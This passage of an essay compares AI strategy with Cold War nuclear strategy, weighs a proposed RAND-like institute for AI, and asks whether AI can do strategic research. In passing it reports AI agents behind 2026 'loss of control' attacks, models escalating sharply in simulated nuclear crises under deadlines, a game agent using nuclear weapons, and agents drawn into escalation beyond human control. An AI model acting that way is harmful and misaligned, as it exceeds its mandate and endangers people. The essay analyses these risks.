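AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so worried about AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Simulations of such launches would matter more if armed forces planned to give AI the authority to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds that evidence about how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems is "nascent" at best.

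The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents are more relevant, because they happened outside a simulation and concerned loss of control. They also affected strategy by helping to change Amodei's mind about slowing down. No single event had such a direct effect on the theory of mutual vulnerability.

Analysts may learn little about the risk of a catastrophe even from many incidents. Suppose companies release 1,000 models without a catastrophe. If every model carried the same independent risk, an analyst could be about 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 0.3 per cent per model. But the next model will be more capable than the previous thousand, and may therefore be more dangerous.

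The new evidence is most useful for questions about AI itself, such as how far it speeds up research. It is less useful for predicting whether companies would slow down if the leader did, though their reactions to one another's announcements provide some clues. It is almost no help in predicting whether China would bomb an American data centre, so on that question AI strategists have about as little to go on as Wohlstetter had in 1959.

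More evidence doesn't necessarily lead to new concepts. In the 1980s scholars learned a great deal from newly opened archives but added few core ideas. In cyber strategy, however, daily intrusions showed that deterrence was a poor fit, which prompted the theory of persistent engagement. Like cyber strategists, AI strategists have borrowed many of their concepts, so evidence could help most by showing which ones to replace.

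### Were the 1950s so different?

Some of these contrasts compare AI with the nuclear age as it looked after 1965. Pruet and colleagues think the closest historical parallel to AI may be the first years of the Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Within three years of that test, the United States had an intercontinental missile in service (by September 1959) and had recovered its first successful satellite photographs of Soviet territory (in August 1960).

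Rivals' capabilities were also hard to judge. In 1955, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) explains that they assumed Moscow would want the same kind of force as Washington. The bombers never appeared, and the fear of a "bomber gap" gave way to fear of a "missile gap". Late in 1957, the CIA forecast 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960, and the Air Force forecast 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

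*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, blames Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's boasting and the self-interest of the American armed services for overestimates of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, gave the highest estimates. Until January 1960, the Pentagon also gave Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, which many people took as predictions of what it would build.

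Estimates of Chinese AI could go wrong in the same way. Ferguson reports that a political committee backed by a co-founder of OpenAI and a large venture capital firm argues that regulation would help China achieve AI superiority. The argument may be correct, but its funders have an interest in the answer, as the Air Force did.

Even the number of nuclear states was hard to predict. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Only China and, secretly, Israel had acquired it by then.

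So the differences in pace and visibility are smaller than they first appear. One important difference remains, because photographs could settle the argument about missiles. To prove that there was no large Soviet force, analysts had to check every place where one might be. The first successful satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes, and by September 1961 the missile gap had largely disappeared from official estimates. A photograph of a data centre shows its size and power supply, but not what its AI can do. In another respect AI is easier to judge, because companies sell access to many of their best models, whereas the Soviet Union never let the Americans test its missiles.

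The early Cold War also shows that strategists don't need good information about a rival to have good ideas. Wohlstetter's idea of the second strike, for example, held up even though his forecast was wrong. If AI strategy is now in a similar period, it should still be producing core ideas, and the nuclear record suggests that progress will level off only once the technology changes more slowly.

The table compares AI strategy with nuclear strategy after 1965:

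| Difference | Effect on the chance of a plateau | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes faster | Less likely while rapid change continues | Moderate; it fits the nuclear record, but cyber strategy is a counterexample |
| More players, including companies | Slightly less likely | Weak; more nuclear states led to few new concepts |
| Private companies develop it | Unclear; they create new problems but may hide the facts | Weak |
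| It has many uses | Less likely for the whole field, but perhaps not for its central questions | Weak |
| Capabilities are harder to see | Little effect | Moderate; the golden age happened despite very poor estimates |
| Thresholds are less sharp | Unclear; an abrupt improvement could end a plateau | Weak; nobody knows how AI will improve |
| AI may act on its own aims | Less likely | Weak to moderate; the problem is new, but some of the main ideas date from 2014 or earlier |
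| Evidence arrives every month | Slightly less likely, mainly by exposing borrowed ideas that don't fit | Weak; cyber strategy supports it, but the 1980s do not |

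## Could a new RAND, or AI systems themselves, produce a similar burst of ideas?

If RAND's working conditions helped cause the golden age, someone could try to recreate them for AI. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) proposes an independent institute with ten senior scholars, four junior ones and 20 to 30 visitors a year. It would cost about $12 million annually. Wallsten, who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, would put it well away from any capital city and let the scholars choose their own questions. He hopes AI companies will endow it with $250 million that they could never take back.

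### The missing vocabulary

Wallsten argues that nuclear strategists gave policymakers a shared vocabulary, and that AI governance lacks one. His main example is the phrase "AI safety", which can mean making AI pursue the goals its makers intended, testing models for dangerous abilities, making everyday products reliable, or designing institutions to govern AI development. He thinks this confusion helps explain why a series of international summits produced so few verifiable commitments.

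The example is good, but AI strategists already share narrower terms, such as alignment and recursive self-improvement, well enough to argue about them in detail. Nuclear strategists also managed for decades without an agreed definition of strategic stability. Wallsten says their vocabulary made nuclear governance possible, and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The ABM Treaty would be a better example, because most of RAND's concepts describe two countries that already have the bomb, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty is mainly about stopping more countries from getting it.

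Drawing on several histories, Wallsten also criticises RAND. He writes that its analysts assumed people were rational and predictable, which led to terrible mistakes in Vietnam. The analysts had enormous influence without democratic oversight, and their theories had little to do with the accidents and improvisation of handling real weapons. Federal funding, staff moving in and out of government, and looser links with universities later weakened the organisation.

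He also accepts that the same ideas might have appeared without RAND, and some did, at Yale and Princeton. This weakens his claim that nuclear strategy came mainly from one institution, and he uses that claim to justify gathering the best people in one place.

### How closely would it match early RAND?

| What early RAND had | What Wallsten proposes |
|---|---|
| Steady money from the Air Force, with few conditions | An endowment that donors can't withdraw |
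| A funder that put up with expensive failures | Redesign or closure if the research has informed no decision after five years |
| Engineers and physicists as colleagues | Fourteen residents from several disciplines, plus visitors |
| Secret data on weapons | No private data from AI companies |
| Practical questions from a customer | Questions the scholars choose |

If someone funds it, the endowment would give the scholars more freedom than the Air Force gave RAND. Wallsten's model is the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico. Its founders hoped for $300 million, but forty years later it operates on $9 million to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit.

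The five-year test is harder to defend, because after five years RAND had not yet produced any of the golden age's main strategic concepts, and its report on bomber bases was still three years away. Wallsten's test, whether the research has informed a policy decision, is easier to pass, but it measures influence rather than new ideas. RAND stayed influential long after it began producing fewer new ideas.

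The biggest difference from RAND may be the lack of a customer. Wohlstetter's work on the second strike began when the Air Force asked about its bombers, and he did it with a team, although Wallsten describes him, Schelling, Brodie and Kahn as peers following their own questions. An institute that keeps its distance from governments and companies will be more independent, but it may never receive a question like the Air Force's.

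### Do strategists need the companies' secrets?

Wallsten thinks the scholars could work without access to private models and data. "Los Alamos built the bomb and RAND figured out how to live with it," he writes. He thinks the nuclear strategists needed only broad facts, such as how destructive the weapons were and how fast they would arrive. He also warns that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill will avoid conclusions it dislikes.

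The history partly supports him, since Wohlstetter's idea of the second strike outlasted his faulty forecast. But some of the broad facts were also secret in the 1950s, such as how light and powerful hydrogen bombs would be.

A similar fact today is how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace, but if AI makes it only twice as fast, the same lead equals one year. Those cases call for different strategies, and outsiders rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish to judge which is closer to the truth.

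So access probably matters less for inventing concepts than for applying them. Wallsten also wants the institute to assess every year whether companies' safety rules constrain them. He is right that the assessors wouldn't need a copy of a model, but they would need to know which releases a company delayed or cancelled because of its rules, and perhaps only the company knows that. One compromise would be to let individual scholars see such records under confidentiality agreements, while the institute took no ongoing funding from the company.

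### Wallsten's own objections

Wallsten raises several objections to his plan. Regulation can protect big companies from competitors, and controlling AI might require controlling computing in general. Governments might do better to copy what works in aviation or to rely on several overlapping bodies. He also considers that AI governance may have no well-defined problem to solve.

Wallsten usually answers objections by saying that someone has to do the research to find out. That is reasonable for the doubts about regulation, since the institute could conclude that governments should leave some risks alone. It doesn't help much with the lack of a well-defined problem. Wallsten says RAND's nuclear work had a common aim, to make catastrophic war less likely, and admits that AI governance has no equivalent. Without a common aim, fourteen clever people may do good work on unrelated questions. He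 cites a study of six interdisciplinary university centres, most of which were loose collections of individuals. Starting with one practical problem, such as how rival companies could slow AI development together and prove they had done so, would reduce this risk.

### Do existing groups already do the work?

RAND has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. According to RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, its researchers are studying deterrence, military competition and great-power conflict over advanced AI. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, collects essays that question whether "arms race" is a good description of US-China competition.

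Scholars are also rethinking Cold War concepts. In a review of the 2026 book *Geopolitics of AI*, Alnajar reports that its editor, Hal Brands, thinks inherited ideas about stability "conceal strategic traps" and that stability will depend on an American lead. Another contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, so that no lead would last. They seem to understand each other but disagree about how quickly rivals catch up, and a better vocabulary would not settle that.

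Wallsten considers such efforts valuable but scattered and too dependent on short grants. They can also be fragile. In April 2024, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which he considers perhaps the most influential group of its kind.

The quick objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suggest that scattered groups are good at criticism, but the critics borrowed most of their concepts. Nobody knows whether fourteen scholars in one place would be more inventive. The money is a minor concern, since $12 million is about 0.01 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024. The effect on existing groups may matter more, because Wallsten admits that the field has few good researchers and the institute would probably hire them away.

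### Leaving questions for AI to answer

Unlike nuclear strategists in 1950, AI strategists might be able to expect machines to take over their research. They already have more questions than they can study, and some want to leave many of them for AI to work on later. If AI soon makes it possible to do a hundred times as much strategic research, work done now on distant problems will add very little.

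Suppose a year's work is worth 10 on a question governments will face soon, and 30 on one they will face much later. Suppose also that if AI eventually does a hundred times as much work on the later question, today's contribution falls to a hundredth of its value, or 0.3. With a 50 per cent chance of that happening, work on the later question is worth about 15 on average, so it remains the better choice. With a 90 per cent chance, it is worth only about 3. The two questions are equally worthwhile when the chance is about 67 per cent.

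The prospect of AI's help is therefore a reason to favour questions that need early answers, but not to ignore all the others. The urgent questions are about decisions that governments and companies will make soon, especially ones that are hard to reverse. For example, if AI is about to weaken the checks on political leaders, people need to work out beforehand which checks will fail. Strategists can probably put off deciding how to share out distant galaxies, or what legal system would suit people living alongside superintelligent agents.

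Some questions also need an early answer because acting on the answer takes years. RAND's study of bomber bases would have been nearly useless if it had appeared in 1960.

The strongest reason not to wait for AI's advice is that AI may be able to automate AI research before it is any good at strategy, so the dangers would arrive before it could help us plan for them. Companies might also keep their best models to themselves and leave outside strategists with weaker ones. And if AI learns to apply existing concepts before it can invent better ones, people should work on the concepts now, though such work is slow and hard to judge.

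Wallsten's institute and a policy of waiting for AI advice rest on opposite assumptions about timing. If the institute took eight years to produce its first important idea, as RAND did in strategy, the idea would come too late for decisions made within five. Waiting fails if dangerous AI arrives before AI can give good advice. If that happens soon, the people already working on the subject will have to do most of the thinking.

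### How good are AI systems at strategy?

AI systems have become very good at forecasting, which is one part of a strategist's job. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the institute last collected their predictions in 2024.

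Better forecasts could help settle some empirical disputes, such as whether China would follow an American slowdown. But forecasting contests use questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. Wohlstetter's record also suggests that forecasting and inventing concepts are separate skills.

The evidence on strategic reasoning is more mixed. *AI Arms and Influence* put three models through simulated nuclear crises, in which they produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. They described escalation as a ladder and discussed the value of seeming unpredictable, much as Kahn and Schelling had. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal, because they predicted that it would hold back. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent of its games. A government would have to be careful about using a model as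 an adviser if a deadline could change its behaviour this much.

One of the tournament's more original results is that a reputation for restraint can invite attack. Parts of this lesson appeared in the models' output during play, but the researcher, Kenneth Payne, drew the general conclusion. Newer models might have produced it themselves.

AI may also miss threats that nobody has told it to look for. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent that was winning a long computer game through trade and alliances. For about a hundred turns, it overlooked the spread of French culture, which threatened to win France the game. It then destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons, but France still won. This was only one game, but noticing a slow change early is much of what governments want from strategists.

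*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr 2026) considers AI that conducts a country's strategy as well as studying it. Mazarr suggests, based on small experiments with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, that such agents would probe each other constantly and make dozens of moves a day. Even models that understood the danger of escalation could be drawn into it, and human leaders might become helpless observers. He calls the evidence anecdotal. If he is right, AI will also create new problems for strategists, because much of deterrence theory assumes that leaders have time to think between moves.

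Research on business strategy doesn't settle how inventive AI can be. Gans's economics paper *AI as Strategist*, which shares its title with Mazarr's chapter, assumes that AI excels where data are plentiful and is less credible where judgement matters. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* assumes that AI can devise new strategies within existing ways of thinking, but leaves open whether strategic innovation can be fully automated.

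AI's success on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to strategy. Developers can train a model to forecast better because they can check its forecasts against what happened. In 1954 nobody could have scored the idea of the second strike that way, because its value became clear only as other people used it. However, much of nuclear strategists' work after 1965, such as finding errors in game theory and building datasets, was easier to check. AI might therefore bring AI strategy something like a much faster version of the 1980s revival, with much better models and evidence but few new concepts.

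Researchers can't easily use nuclear history to test whether AI could have produced the golden age's ideas, because today's models have learned from text that discusses them. They could train a model only on text from before 1951 and ask it where to base US bombers. If it came up with the idea of a second-strike force, that would be strong evidence that AI can invent core ideas.

### What to look for by 2028 and 2032

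The dates for a new institute assume that it opens in 2027.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A new institute would produce core ideas | By the end of 2032, rival groups use or argue against at least two of its concepts | By then it has produced mostly summaries and assessments |
| Existing groups are enough | By the end of 2028, they have produced a widely used concept that nuclear strategists did not have | They are still mainly adapting deterrence and arms control |
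| Strategists need private information | By the end of 2028, newly released company data overturn a leading strategic argument | New data change the estimates but not the arguments |
| AI can do strategic research | By the end of 2028, experts who don't know who wrote what rate AI's papers on open questions as highly as the best human ones, and strategists adopt a concept that AI proposed | AI produces excellent forecasts and models, but people still supply the new concepts |
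| Most late questions can wait | By the end of 2028, AI gives useful strategic advice before it has fully automated AI research | AI automates its own research first, or governments make lasting decisions on questions that strategists had put off |
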